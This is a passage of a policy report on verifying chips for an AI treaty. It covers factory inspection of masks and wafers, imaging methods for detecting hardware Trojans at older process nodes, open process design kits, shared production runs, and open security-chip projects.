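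Aarne and Petrie conclude that tampering with even a few chips would be extremely difficult. The attacker would have to corrupt several machines without the inspectors noticing, alter particular batches, rig the random routing so that those batches reached a corrupt test site, and then escape the final sample. Their conclusion is too optimistic about changes that ordinary tests cannot detect. A factory that weakened the random-number generator, as Becker and colleagues did, would not need to rig the routing, because the chips could pass at any test site. The plan would then depend on the sampled imaging and on what the inspectors could see inside the factory.

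### A walk through the fab

The features of a chip's pattern are too small for inspectors to watch them form, but inspectors can number, count and seal the masks that carry the pattern and the wafers that receive it. If the masks are correct, the machines use only those masks, and the inspectors can account for every wafer, the chips should have the right pattern. Each condition can fail at a different point in the factory.

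Before the foundry sends the approved layout to the mask maker, its software distorts the shapes to allow for the way light blurs them and adds filler shapes in empty areas to keep each layer flat. The resulting mask file therefore differs from the layout both states approved, and a small malicious change could go unnoticed among the legitimate ones. An inspector could repeat the conversion on an independent computer and compare the results, but the foundry would first have to hand over its conversion rules, which are among its more valuable secrets.

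Mask makers already use machines that compare a finished mask with its design file. Inspectors could bring their own copy of the file, watch the comparison, and lock the mask in a case that opens only when both sides are present. The INF Treaty used a similar rule for stored inspection equipment.

Checking the masks is probably the most useful check in the factory, because a few dozen masks determine the pattern of every chip. Inspectors could even detect many changes to dopants, because the altered shapes are much easier to see on the mask than in the silicon. A record signed by inspectors from both rivals would also be credible to other governments, since the two would have little reason to lie together.

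The comparison does not help if someone later uses a different mask. The risk is greatest at the lithography machine, whose instructions can specify different masks for different positions on the same wafer. A dishonest operator could use a second mask to print a handful of altered chips among hundreds of good ones. Inspectors would need a camera where masks enter the machine and would have to be present whenever someone opened a mask case.

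Factories usually process wafers in batches of up to 25 and number each wafer. Inspectors could record every blank wafer that enters the factory and later account for it as finished, rejected, broken or used for a test. An extra batch would show up as a discrepancy. Someone could still swap a wafer for another with the same number, so inspectors would also need to follow the batches between machines.

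A batch typically spends one to three months in the factory and goes through several hundred steps. No inspector could follow it in person the whole way, but cameras could record its movements, and inspectors could investigate any unexplained stop.

A tool recipe is the list of settings for one manufacturing step, such as temperature, gas flow and time. Inspectors could keep a copy of each approved recipe and compare it with the machine's log. The log might be false, so inspectors could also use their own instruments to measure the small test circuits that wafers usually carry between chips. These measurements would show whether the transistors behaved as expected.

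Most recipes affect the whole wafer, so changing one is a poor way to add a back door to a particular circuit but a better way to sabotage the chips, for example by making them wear out early. Such small changes could fall within the normal variation between wafers, and the inspectors might discover them only when the chips began to fail in service.

When a machine prints a pattern out of position, staff can often wash off the light-sensitive coating and print the layer again. This routine step, called rework, gives a dishonest factory an excuse to take a wafer off its normal route and expose it a second time. The treaty could require both sides to approve each case, and inspectors could confirm which mask the machine used the second time.

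A rejected wafer may still contain many working chips. An attacker could use them to practise breaking into verification modules, or alter one and later swap it for a registered chip. Rejected wafers should therefore stay under joint seal until inspectors from both sides watch them being crushed.

Many chip companies have a focused ion beam, an instrument that can cut or add wires on a single chip. Engineers use it to test design corrections, but it would also let someone alter one chip without making a mask. Inspectors could seal the instrument or insist on its removal. Someone could still alter a chip elsewhere if it left the factory unnoticed, so inspectors have to keep counting after the wafers are cut into separate chips.

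Inspectors could also pull a random wafer from the line once the transistors were complete and image it before the wiring covered them. In a run of 100 wafers, this would use up 1 per cent of the output. The image could reveal a visible change made to every wafer, but if only one wafer had been altered, the inspectors would have just a 1 per cent chance of picking it.

The inspectors would still be unable to see inside the machines' control software or confirm by direct observation that a particular chip in service was good. Employees might notice things that cameras miss, such as a colleague who keeps handling the same batch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that whistleblower programmes and interviews could help verify claims about AI chip production. But staff would speak less freely in a country that treats disclosure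 to foreigners as treason.

Resident inspection would still help against a single bad chip, the problem sampling handles worst. To plant one under close supervision, a factory would have to bring in a hidden mask, swap a wafer, or get a chip to an ion beam and back. Such supervision protects the Prover better than sampling does, although nobody has measured how often inspectors would catch these attempts.

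### Trade secrets and espionage

A foundry's conversion rules and recipes take years to develop, and inspectors would need access to many of them. Sensitive design documents posed a similar problem at Rokkasho. Johnson and Ehinger recommend keeping such documents at the plant under the seals of both the IAEA and the state. Chip inspectors could similarly consult the recipes on an isolated computer that never leaves the site.

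Laboratory work could also be done on site. The IAEA and Japan have jointly operated a laboratory at Rokkasho since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. A joint laboratory in a chip factory would let both sides examine wafers without taking them away. Each state would still want to send some finished chips to its own laboratory, because it could not be sure that the shared instruments gave correct results.

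The factory's owner would also need a say. Hercules, a private company, owned the Magna plant and had to train all its employees in security before the Soviet inspectors arrived. GAO later advised that companies should have the chance to respond to treaty proposals that affect their property. A foundry would probably ask for compensation and might refuse to take part unless its government insisted.

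Seals and training would not stop inspectors from learning by watching. Under the INF Treaty, the host could reject any proposed resident inspector within 20 days, examined the equipment that inspectors brought in, and decided where they could travel. A nurse who worked with the Americans at Votkinsk recalled that they had to request every outing a day in advance and always had an escort. But those inspectors stayed outside the plant. Chip inspectors would spend months among the machines, and an experienced engineer could learn much about how to run them. The United States would hardly want Chinese engineers to gain that knowledge at an advanced factory while it uses export controls to try to keep it from China.

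Inspectors could also tamper with the chips. An inspector who handled a mask could swap it, and one who installed a camera could hide something else in its housing. The factory's technicians should therefore do all the handling while inspectors from both sides watch. Each side should examine the other's instruments before they enter the building, and neither should be able to open a mask case or a wafer store alone.

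### A shared factory or a dedicated line

Most foundries make chips for many customers on the same machines. The notes to a draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on AI risk, argue that inspectors could monitor the production of AI accelerators with little effect on other products. Accelerators are easy to tell from smartphone chips, for example by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

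Resident inspectors would struggle to detect tampering with verification chips, because an altered copy of such a small chip would look like the approved one. In a shared factory, a second set of masks could sit among hundreds that belonged to other customers. The inspectors could not rule out a hidden mask without examining those customers' designs, which the customers would not want foreign inspectors to see.

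A production line reserved for verification chips would avoid this conflict. Any mask or wafer not listed in the treaty's register would be suspect, and inspectors could search the whole area. If the line used an older process, its trade secrets would also be less valuable, and both states might already know most of them.

The disadvantage of a dedicated line is that it would be idle most of the time. A treaty might need about 100 wafers for small verification chips, while a commercial factory may process thousands in a month. More powerful guarantee processors would need more wafers, but probably still too few to keep a full-size line busy for years.

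The states could instead take over a small older line for a single production run. They would remove other customers' masks and wafers, search the area, make all the chips and spares they needed in two or three months, and then return the line to its owner. The IAEA's first inspections of a reprocessing plant followed this pattern. In 1969 its inspectors lived near the West Valley plant in New York State during two runs and went in to observe the important measurements. Three months of monitoring at the INF rate would cost less than $10 million, though engineers who understand chip production would cost more than missile inspectors.

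Before a single supervised run, the factory's owner would have years to tamper with the machines, and a search might not find altered control software. Permanent inspectors on a dedicated line would reduce this risk because they could record every repair and update from the day the machines were installed. For a first agreement, a supervised run in a third country still seems more practical, because it would be much faster to arrange and neither rival would have to admit the other to its own factories. At the end of the run, the inspectors should destroy the masks or take them away under joint seal. Otherwise, the factory could use them to make more genuine chips, uncounted, after the inspectors left.

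## Older process nodes that each state can make and inspect

An older production line is easier to borrow for a supervised run, and its chips may also be easier to trust. A strong argument for mature nodes is that China and the United States can both run these processes already, so neither would depend on the other for supply. Another argument is that older chips have larger features, which are easier to photograph and check, but this depends on the inspection method. With the most common method, going back from 28 nm to 40 nm helps a good deal, but going back further may not.

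### Factories within reach

The table names one factory for each node in each region.

| Node | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | Hua Hong, Shanghai | Tower, Newport Beach | X-FAB, Corbeil-Essonnes |
| 130 nm | SMIC, Shanghai | SkyWater, Bloomington | IHP, Frankfurt (Oder) |
| 65 nm | Hua Hong, Wuxi | SkyWater, Austin | STMicroelectronics, Crolles |
| 28 nm | SMIC, Beijing | Samsung, Austin | GlobalFoundries, Dresden |

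China has about a third of the world's mature-node foundry capacity and the United States has less than a tenth, according to industry estimates. In the third quarter of 2025, SMIC could process slightly more than a million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month, mostly at mature nodes, and Hua Hong could process more than 400,000. The Austin plant that SkyWater bought from Germany's Infineon in June 2025 can start about 33,000 wafers a month. A joint venture led by TSMC is building a plant in Dresden, Germany, for 28 nm and finer chips. It plans to start production in 2027 and eventually make 40,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers a month.

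The imbalance hardly matters for a treaty, because a hundred wafers, enough for about 100,000 small verification chips, would use less than five minutes of SMIC's capacity and a few hours of the Austin plant's. Export controls are also less of an obstacle than they are for the most advanced nodes, because the US rules on chip-making equipment mainly target logic chips at 16 nm and smaller.

A state that can make the chip itself has a fallback if the other stops deliveries. It also has engineers who know the process well enough to judge whether a rival factory's explanation for an odd mask or machine setting is plausible. But being able to make the chip doesn't give either state a reason to trust the other's chips.

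A state also could not check the chip by making its own copy and comparing the two under a microscope. SMIC and SkyWater have different cell libraries, so chips made from the same code would have different layouts. An inspector needs the layout for the factory that made the chip, and most foundries keep the necessary details secret even for old processes, though a few have published them.

### Photographing the cells

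Technicians mill away most of a chip's silicon from the back and dissolve the rest with a chemical, then photograph the cells with an electron microscope. The pictures show which cells the factory placed and where. To check the upper wiring, they have to strip another chip layer by layer from the front.

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Nobody could add a Trojan to the finished chips, so one group altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The other group had to find where the chips and the files differed, without knowing what had changed or where.

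Each chip differed from the file at ten random positions. At four of them, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, as if a factory had added logic. At the other six, the chip had a different cell from the one in the file, as if a factory had swapped it. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues searched the same images for the same swaps using a different method.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
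|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found, Puschner | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found, Puschner | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for swaps, Puschner | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Swapped cells found, Dorschel | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for swaps, Dorschel | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
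| Different cells with identical contacts, Dorschel | 1 pair | none | 1 pair | 5 pairs |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all swapped cells on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The search for added cells produced another 21 false alarms, bringing the total to 517 among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of those 517.

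Detection worked better on the older chips, but the sample was small. The method found all 18 swaps at the three older nodes, which does not prove that it finds nearly all swaps. If it missed 15 per cent of them, a team would still find all 18 about one time in twenty. False alarms did not rise steadily as features shrank, since the 90 nm chip produced slightly more than the 28 nm chip as a share of all cells.

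Using an older chip saves little imaging time. The microscope took about 34 hours to photograph the 90 nm chip and 36 hours for the 28 nm chip, which has three times as many cells. At 34 hours each, a sample of 30 chips would take one microscope about six weeks. A suitable instrument can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Flashbots, which many governments could afford. A university group inspected these four chips with help from Germany's federal police, so a third country could repeat an inspection if the United States and China disagreed about the result.

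### When two cells look the same

Random swaps are an easy test because a competent attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images, which a better microscope could fix, or from the cells themselves.

They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, which show up as bright spots in the images. To remove the effect of dust and blur, they combined up to 50 pictures of each type. They gave each pair of cells a score from 0, where all the vias match, to 1, where none do. The average was between 0.63 and 0.65 at 90, 65 and 40 nm, but only 0.5 at 28 nm. The 28 nm cells themselves are more alike, and sharper pictures alone will not separate two cells whose vias are in the same places.

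Above 28 nm, the age of the process mattered less than the particular library. The 40 nm library had the fewest close lookalikes of the four. The 65 nm library had the second most, behind the 28 nm library, although none of the 65 nm pairs matched exactly. The study tested only one library at each node, so it cannot show whether another foundry's 65 nm cells would be better. It also did not test 130 or 180 nm, the nodes people usually mean when they call old chips inspectable.

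The newer search method found all the swaps at 28 nm with about a quarter as many false alarms as the older one, but at 65 nm it misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms. An inspector could use both methods and rely on whichever suits the images. The newer method ran on a laptop and required two to four hours of human checking for each library.

Dorschel and colleagues redesigned their 28 nm test processor without the nine types of cell that made up the five identical-looking pairs. This increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent, and worsened its timing by 0.047 per cent. A dishonest factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would not look exactly like any cell that belonged in the design. A treaty could require this kind of redesign at any node with almost no effect on area, timing or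 power, and it would remove much of the disadvantage of 28 nm. It would not help against altered dopants, which these pictures do not show at any node.

### Looking without destroying

Inspection that destroys chips can cover only a sample, so it gives a Prover little protection against a single bad chip. X-rays and infrared light can pass through silicon, but neither yet gives inspectors a sharp picture of a whole working chip.

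| Method | Finest detail | Time | Equipment | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Single vias at 28 nm | 23 to 53 hours for 1 to 2 mm² | Microscope costing up to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Destroyed |
| Laboratory X-ray | 75 to 80 nm | 10 hours for about 25 by 10 microns | Custom-built instrument | Upper layers ground off |
| Synchrotron X-ray | 19 nm | 53 hours for a circle 40 microns wide | Particle accelerator | Thinned to 20 microns |
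| Infrared | About 1,000 nm | Minutes for a whole chip | Modified camera and microscope | Survives |

The laboratory X-ray figures come from NIST. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, scanned part of a 130 nm chip and could make out wiring features 160 nm wide. An electron beam struck a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, producing X-rays that passed through the circuit to a detector. An earlier detector needed about 240 hours to scan the same region, and the team calculated that the new one could have produced a similar picture in less than two hours. But the region was so small that, at ten hours for each such patch, scanning one square millimetre would take more than three years.

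A synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, gives much finer pictures. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019), in *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, used one in Switzerland to scan a chip they had ground down from the back. They took 2,872 views at 67 seconds each. The chip was a 16 nm design and the resolution was 18.9 nm, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*. At that rate, scanning a square millimetre would have taken almost five years.

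Scans are getting faster. Physics Today (2024) reports that the same institute later reached 4 nm resolution in a 40-hour scan, and that an upgrade to its accelerator could in theory cut this to one hour. A similar speedup would let the 2019 method scan a square millimetre in about six weeks. Even then, a synchrotron could settle a dispute over one suspicious spot but could not screen every chip. China and the United States both have synchrotrons, so each could repeat the other's scan.

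Infrared inspection is fast and cheap enough to cover every chip, but it shows much less. The hardware engineer Huang (2023) proposed shining light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nm through the back of a chip and photographing the circuit with a slightly modified digital camera. The chip can stay on its circuit board if its package leaves the back exposed. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, describes an automated machine that images a whole chip in minutes. At five minutes a chip, ten such machines could examine 100,000 chips in about five weeks.

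The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about a micron, so larger cells are easier to inspect. Huang expects to count the gates on a 130 nm chip. At 22 nm, a gate may cover only a few pixels, so the image can only bound the amount of extra logic to within a couple of dozen flip-flops (cells that each store one bit).

Inspectors can also count memory, because a back door may need somewhere to keep stolen data. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) reports that even at 22 nm an infrared picture shows every block of memory and the number of columns in it, so a factory could not hide several kilobytes. A single extra row could hold a copy of a cryptographic key. Someone with special access to the factory might add one unnoticed at 22 nm, but not at an older node.

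Infrared imaging cannot show the upper wiring or distinguish most similar cells, so Huang combines it with an electrical test. Many chips include a scan chain, extra wiring that links their storage cells so that a tester can load a pattern, run the logic and read out the result. A Trojan could detect the test and produce correct outputs until it ended, but that would require extra gates, and the infrared image limits their number.

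The combination might also catch the lookalike cells that go undetected under the electron microscope. A gate swapped for its opposite gives wrong outputs, so a test that exercises it should reveal the change unless further logic hides it. Dorschel and colleagues expected that many functional tests would have trouble detecting their swaps, but they did not try any electrical tests. The idea needs a trial on real chips before a treaty relies on it.

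Because a scan chain could also expose secrets, Huang suggests letting the user run the test and then permanently disabling the chain by blowing a fuse. Under a treaty, both states could watch the test and the blowing of the fuse before the chip received its key.

### A processor from the 1970s

Nuclear arms control researchers have taken the idea of using old technology much further. They designed information barriers to keep warhead measurements from revealing secrets. These devices analyse a warhead's radiation inside a closed box and display only a pass or a fail. After about thirty years of work, nobody had built one that both the host and the inspectors would accept.

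*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a radiation measurement system built around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s. It has 4,237 transistors, with features about 8 microns in size, and runs at about 1 MHz.

The device counts gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 256 channels, which the software merges into 12 broad bins. It then compares the counts with a template recorded from an object that both sides accept as genuine. If *M*ᵢ is the measured count in bin *i* and *T*ᵢ is the count in the template, the software calculates

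χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

over the 12 bins. A small total means that the two match. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their demonstration and left the real figure to negotiators.

Tests of the device used small radioactive sources in place of a warhead. The genuine object was a cobalt-60 source, and the fake was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. In 150 measurements of each, the totals for the two never overlapped. At the count rate expected in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. The program occupies about 4,000 bytes and needs fewer than 1,500 more to run.

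Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a 1970s processor such as the 6502. It is so limited that it has very little room for hidden functions, and its manufacturer could hardly have planted a back door to compromise a device designed forty years later. It also helps that enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

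The argument about age holds only if the processor really is old. A state could make a new chip, print a 1983 date on it and put it in the socket, so Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's age or check its circuit with X-rays. The argument also doesn't apply to the new boards they designed to connect the detector.

The 6502 is too slow for the main work of an AI treaty. It needs at least two clock cycles per instruction, so at 1 MHz it can carry out at most 500,000 instructions a second. A link running at 100 gigabits per second delivers 12.5 billion bytes a second, or 25,000 bytes for each of those instructions. States could instead buy general-purpose chips made in the 2000s, before anyone had proposed verifying AI agreements. Those chips would be fast enough for simple jobs, but their designs are mostly secret, and an intelligence service might already have weakened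 their cryptography for other reasons. The argument about age does not apply to a newly made 130 nm chip, because its maker knows what it is for.

### The price of large transistors

Flashbots estimates that a chip made at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much and be five to ten times worse in speed or power. Most of the extra cost comes from area. Each side of a cell is about 130/28 times as long, so a circuit that fills 1 square millimetre at 28 nm needs about 22 square millimetres at 130 nm. This is tolerable for a small verification chip, because more than a thousand chips of that size would still fit on a 200 mm wafer.

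A more serious drawback is that an older chip is easier to attack after delivery. Flashbots points out that denser chips are much harder to probe with needles, and that their secrets are harder to pick up from electromagnetic emissions. The Prover, which keeps the verification chip for years, would gain most from extracting its signing key. An older node therefore makes the factory easier to check but leaves the Verifier more exposed to the Prover. Infrared inspection also requires the back of the chip to be exposed, which gives an attacker a way in. Inspectors would have to examine the chip before technicians seal it in its enclosure, and the enclosure would then have to protect a more vulnerable chip.

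Chips made on older nodes are too slow for some jobs. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, processes data in blocks of 512 bits and puts each block through 64 rounds, so a simple circuit that completes one round per clock cycle handles 8 bits per cycle. At 200 MHz, a reasonable speed for a 130 nm chip, the circuit would process 1.6 gigabits per second. A 65 nm chip at 500 MHz would process 4 gigabits per second. A 28 nm chip would process 8 gigabits per second at 1 GHz, which is achievable with careful design, according to bunniestudios.

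One such circuit at 130 nm could keep up with an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second, and three at 65 nm could handle 10 gigabits per second. A link of 100 gigabits per second would need 63 circuits at 130 nm, 25 at 65 nm or 13 at 28 nm. Even 63 might fit on one chip, and they can work on separate groups of packets. Receiving the data is harder, because such a link commonly carries 25 gigabits per second on each of four channels, which is too fast for ordinary 130 nm transistors. A faster chip could receive the data and pass some of it to the older one, but the two states would then have to trust the faster chip, which could pass on packets that never crossed the cable.

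A guarantee processor is even less feasible on an older node. To recheck the work of one of Blackwell's 192 computing units, it would need to perform about 10 trillion operations a second. At 200 MHz, that would take about 26,000 multiplying circuits, all working on every cycle, whereas graphics chips of the 130 nm era had a few dozen.

A slow chip can still do plenty of useful work. Smart cards made at 130 and 90 nm have signed messages for years. A verification chip at either node could hold the signing key, read power sensors, watch the enclosure for tampering, check the licences that some off-switch designs require, and add up operation counts from many accelerators. It could also sign hashes computed by faster hardware, though its signature would show only that it had received those hashes. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a more capable chip that Huang designed for infrared inspection.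 It is made at 22 nm and has a 350 MHz main processor.

For these slower jobs, 65 or 40 nm looks better than 130 nm if the inspectors rely on electron microscopes. Puschner's group found every change at both nodes, factories in both countries can make the chips, and the smaller features are harder for the Prover to probe. Choosing 130 nm makes the most sense when the Prover mainly fears a single bad chip, because at that size an infrared camera may be able to count the gates on every chip before it goes into service.

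## Open process kits and shared production runs

An inspector who photographs a chip needs its layout for comparison, but the chip's designer often has no right to share it. A team can publish the design code it wrote, but turning that code into a layout requires the foundry's process design kit (PDK), which most foundries supply only under confidentiality agreements. Flashbots explains that these agreements also cover any layout drawn with the kit. A design can therefore be public down to the netlist while its layout remains confidential.

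Gürkaynak's *End-to-end open-source IC Design* describes a clock circuit that a group at ETH Zürich designed and had made in processes from UMC, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. Others repeatedly ask for the design, and the group would like to share it. But the group would first need the foundry's permission, usually through an agreement among several parties, and perhaps also that of the standard cells' owner.

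Two states that order a chip together could require the foundry to give the layout to both their laboratories in confidence, but other governments would have to trust two interested parties. Flashbots suggests a compromise in which a committee sees the process kit and the layout. Its members confirm that the layout follows from the public netlist and that a picture of a real chip matches the layout, and outsiders then use the picture as their reference. In the original proposal the foundry picks the committee, and a treaty would have to change that. A foundry that keeps its layouts secret may also object to publishing the picture, because it reveals much the same information.

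A foundry can remove the problem by publishing its process kit, because designers can then publish their layouts too. Edwards recounts in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* that kits had been secret for more than twenty years when Google paid for the US foundry SkyWater to open one in 2020.

### What the open kits contain

*Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) lists four open kits for processes that a factory actually runs.

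| Kit | Opened | Factory | Layouts of the cells | Notable feature or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWater 130 nm | 2020 | Minnesota, US | Public | Optional memory that keeps data without power |
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm | 2022 | Singapore | Public | Still labelled experimental in October 2025 |
| IHP 130 nm | 2023 | Frankfurt (Oder), Germany | Public | Few standard cells at first |
| ICsprout 55 nm | 2025 | Zhejiang, China | Not in the first release | No memory or clock blocks at first |

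Japan has a fifth open process kit, for a much older process. *[report] OpenSUSI Open Source Ecosystem in Japan* (2026) describes a 1-micron kit based on technology from the car-parts maker Tokai Rika. Features that large are easy to inspect, but a circuit that fills 1 square millimetre at 130 nm would need about 59 square millimetres at 1 micron.

The Chinese kit matters most for a treaty, because without it every open process suitable for a verification chip would belong to the United States or its partners. The Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University set up ICsprout, the foundry that wrote the kit, in 2021. ICsprout says it wrote its own kit partly to avoid the influence of foreign policies on open-source production. *ECOS Studio* (王, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ICsprout had made a working processor that runs at 100 MHz.

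ICsprout's kit does not yet give an inspector a full reference. ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025) notes that the first release left out the cells' layouts and promises more content later. The released files show only each cell's edges and contacts, which designers need to place the cells and wire them together. An inspector could use these files to check the wiring between cells but not the transistors inside them. ICsprout also forbids commercial mass production with the kit and expects to support only small test batches for teaching and research.

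The other kits have gaps that matter for a security chip. Flashbots says they have poor support for SRAM, the fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A verification chip also needs memory that survives a power cut, or some other way to keep its identity. SkyWater's kit has a variant with resistive memory, which stores data without power (open_pdks, 2025). IHP (2025) arranged free access to one-time-programmable memory and a circuit that derives an identity from manufacturing variation for its own process, but only for non-commercial academic research, so a treaty would need a different licence. The states should also insist on inspecting the design of the memory and identity circuits, because a closed block that holds the key would defeat the purpose of an open kit.

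Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in an open kit. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130nm Developed by Students* (2026) describes one addition to the German kit, and ETH Zürich's EZ130V1 library has 213 cells, about three times as many as IHP's original set. Treaty engineers could also design a library without the pairs of lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found in other libraries.

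Open kits also work with open design software, so each state can generate the layout for itself. If both use the same code, settings, and versions of the kit and tools, they should get the same layout and can compare the files. Open tools produce less efficient circuits than commercial ones. In *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP*, Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) designed a small control circuit in IHP's kit with both open and commercial tools. The open-tool version was 53 per cent larger and used 118 per cent more power, which would be acceptable for a small verification chip.

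### How a shared run works

Masks are a large fixed cost. Northwest AI Hub (2026), a US research programme, puts a full set for a 28 nm chip at more than $1.1 million. Masks for older processes are cheaper, but still too expensive for a team that wants fifty chips. On a shared run, or shuttle, an organiser places designs from many customers on one mask set. The foundry makes a few wafers, a contractor cuts them up, and each customer receives the pieces with its design.

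The Singapore company wafer.space sells places on shared production runs at GlobalFoundries' Singapore factory. In its second run, a design of about 20 square millimetres cost $7,500 for 1,000 chips, and a design half that size cost $4,500. Designs were due by 14 July 2026, and the company planned to ship the chips early in the fourth quarter. Chips from its first run work, according to Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180*.

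Most other shuttles deliver far fewer chips. IHP's basic offer is 20 unpackaged chips after six to eight months, according to Grabinski's *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (2025). IHP has also used German public money to run free shuttles, but only for non-commercial designs. Prices rise steeply at finer nodes. Europractice, which arranges production for European universities and companies, lists GlobalFoundries' open 180 nm process at €913 per square millimetre and its closed 28 nm process at €12,430.

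### After Efabless

Efabless, a small American company, organised most open-source shuttles until it ran out of funding and closed in early 2025. Tiny Tapeout, which combines hundreds of small designs on a single chip, had depended on Efabless for production. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reported that one of its batches was waiting for packaging at the time and another was still in SkyWater's factory.

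Several organisations have since taken over the work. Tim Ansell, who started Google's free shuttles, founded wafer.space. Former Efabless staff founded ChipFoundry to restore access to SkyWater's process, and in November 2025 it accepted a Tiny Tapeout chip carrying 316 designs. Tiny Tapeout warns that ChipFoundry goes ahead with a run only if customers fill at least half the places. The design-software company Cadence runs its own SkyWater shuttle and supplies 40 chips per design. IHP runs shuttles at its own factory.

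SkyWater also has a new owner. IonQ, an American quantum computing company, completed its $1.8 billion purchase of SkyWater on 31 July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the deal without conditions because its two leaders could not agree on any, according to *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry* (Godoy, 2026). The commission's chairman had wanted IonQ to guarantee rival quantum companies fair access to the factory. SkyWater says it will keep serving all its foundry customers, and it remains a trusted foundry for the US military.

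The owner of an open process kit can stop running the process, even though it cannot recall the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. A treaty that relied on an open kit would therefore also need a long-term contract with the factory.

### A German security chip

The closest thing to an open verification chip is a hardware security module from the German project VE-HEP, which began in March 2021 with government funding. The chip holds secret keys and does cryptography with them, and the project intended it mainly for cars. *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, by Henkes, Reith and colleagues, describes a processor with an encryption circuit, an arithmetic unit for the large numbers that signatures require, and 256 kilobytes of memory. Its target speed is 25 MHz.

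The first version covered 11.5 square millimetres, of which memory took up 10.2. The chip needs this much memory because it has no permanent storage for its software and must reload it each time it starts.

IHP made three versions of the chip. The first two used its confidential kit, because no European open kit existed when the project began, and both worked. For the third, the team moved to the open kit without changing the design code. OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* reports that the third chip had reached testing on a circuit board. HEP-Alliance's *hsm* contains the files for building it and notes that signal pins on the chip's east side caused problems for the wiring software.

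Publishing the code made some checks possible. Henkes and colleagues used mathematical proofs to check whether the processor followed its specification, and found several bugs that appeared only in rare cases. They also wrote software that protects an encryption circuit by splitting each secret into random shares, so that power measurements reveal less. They tested it on a reprogrammable chip and planned to repeat the tests on the manufactured chip.

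The module has no permanent memory and no trustworthy random-number generator, which would rule it out for a treaty. Without these parts, it cannot create its own signing key or keep one through a power cut. The team found no suitable open versions but hopes to add such parts in a later project. IHP's roadmap (2025) includes publicly funded work on a memory generator and two kinds of permanent storage.

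The manufacturing process was not fully open either. In the early versions, the team needed commercial software to insert the scan chain and check the layout. IHP then used its own tools to add filler metal, so the finished chip contained shapes that the designers had not drawn. An inspector would need the final file, which includes the filler.

The project also found a problem for any chip with a scan chain. In experiments on another IHP chip and an Intel FPGA, Henkes and colleagues used optical probes to locate the chain's storage cells. They report that an attacker who knows their locations can read secrets from them even when the test mode is disabled. Blowing a fuse after inspection, as Huang suggests, would not stop this attack, and a public layout would show the attacker where the cells are. The Prover would have the layout anyway, so the enclosure has to provide the protection.

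### OpenTitan and Baochip

Two better-equipped security chips come from projects that publish much of their design but use closed processes. OpenTitan is a root of trust developed by Google and several partners, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures chips based on it. Huang's Baochip-1x has built-in permanent memory, and Huang has published its computing logic. Flashbots explains that projects such as OpenTitan keep their layouts closed to use better processes than the open ones.

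Anyone can study the published code of these chips for design flaws, but without the layout an outsider cannot tell whether the factory followed that code. Infrared inspection partly makes up for the missing layout with Baochip.

If only the United States and China had to trust the chip, a closed process with guaranteed access to the layout would probably be the better choice today. It offers permanent memory and a finer node, and both states could still inspect everything. An open process is better for convincing everyone else, but the German module shows that it still needs much work before it can produce a complete security chip.

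### What a shuttle could do for a treaty

A shuttle would be a good way to test how well inspection works. Puschner and colleagues could alter only design files, not chips. With a shuttle, the United States could order 1,000 unaltered chips and 1,000 copies with a hidden change, mix some of each, and challenge a Chinese laboratory to sort them. The two sides could then swap roles. Two full-size slots at wafer.space would cost $15,000.

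Such an exercise could cover the changes that are hardest to see. The team hiding the change could swap in lookalike cells to find out whether electrical tests catch them. It could also try altered dopants, if the altered drawing passes the foundry's checks. The results would give negotiators a measured detection rate for their sampling calculations.

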